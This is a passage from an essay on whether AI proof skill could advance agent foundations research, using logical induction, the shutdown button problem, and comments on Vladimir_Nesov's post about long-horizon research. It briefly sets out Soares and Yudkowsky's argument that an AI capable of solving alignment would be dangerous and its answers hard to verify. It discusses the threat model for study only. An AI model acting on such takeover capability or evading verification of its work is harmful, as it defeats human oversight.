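AI's success with famous conjectures shows how much skill at proof can achieve when someone has already chosen the concepts. Scientific American described an AI-generated proof about covering a network with loops so that every link lies on exactly two of them. The proof needed surprisingly few new ideas because it combined methods people had already tried and took them slightly further. That kind of work suits a model that can draw on the whole literature and run without rest.

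The history of logical induction gives a rough idea of how much a perfect prover would have helped MIRI's theorists, who had to choose their own concepts. Garrabrant and his colleagues spent about 26 months finding the right criterion, then seven months developing the theory and writing it up. A machine that instantly supplied every proof after that criterion was found would have saved at most about a fifth of the total time.

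That estimate is too low, because proofs also helped the group choose its concepts. An AI that could show in minutes that a proposed algorithm failed might have cut months from the search. Skill at proof can therefore make up for some lack of insight when researchers can state exact requirements. The shutdown button problem is a good candidate, because a model could search for a preference that meets the 2015 requirements or try to prove that none exists. If strong models seriously tried this and failed, that would be better evidence that the problem is hard than the program's own failure was.

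Current AI is therefore an incomplete test of the ability explanation. Its enormous skill at proof has not been enough so far, but we can't infer from this what a person could do with much better judgment about concepts, the kind of ability Soares and Yudkowsky want to increase.

### Handing over the unfinished theory

If AI later acquires that judgment, the theorists' incomplete work could still be useful. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Vladimir_Nesov (2025) argued that researchers should work on theories such as agent foundations even if humans would need decades to finish them. People can direct an AI researcher toward a line of work only as well as they understand it. A half-developed theory lets them make a more definite request and rely less on the AI's own judgment about what matters. On this view, the program could succeed even if its theorists never solved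 the problems.

Several readers doubted that anyone would take up the work. In the comments on *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that AI companies will decide what their AI researchers do, so those researchers may never work on a theory that company leaders don't respect. John Wentworth replied that outsiders can use models nearly as good as the best for their own projects, as they already do. Thane Ruthenis thought this access might end if companies came to see it as too dangerous or less profitable than using the models themselves.

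Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter, thought a short deadline reduces the value of such research by a factor of about ten, because the same people could be working on existing AI systems or on policy. A flawed theory might also mislead future AI researchers. This objection is hard to dismiss because experts still disagree about whether agent foundations is relevant to the systems people build. Charbel-Raphaël also suspected theorists liked the argument because it justified what they were already doing.

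Soares and Yudkowsky object to having AI solve alignment. They argue that a system able to solve a deep problem that defeats the best humans would already be smart enough to be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. The first point is weaker now that, in 2026, AI systems have, without threatening to take over the world, solved problems that defeated the best mathematicians. The second point is stronger, because people would still have to judge whether a proof used the right definition of "safe", and Soares and Yudkowsky don't trust that judgment.

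One commenter on Nesov's post concluded that, before researchers hand a problem to an AI, they should concentrate on ways to verify an approach to it. People could already check an AI's new method for logical uncertainty against precise requirements. A theorist who found a similarly clear test for logical counterfactuals would make that problem easier to give to an AI, even without solving it.
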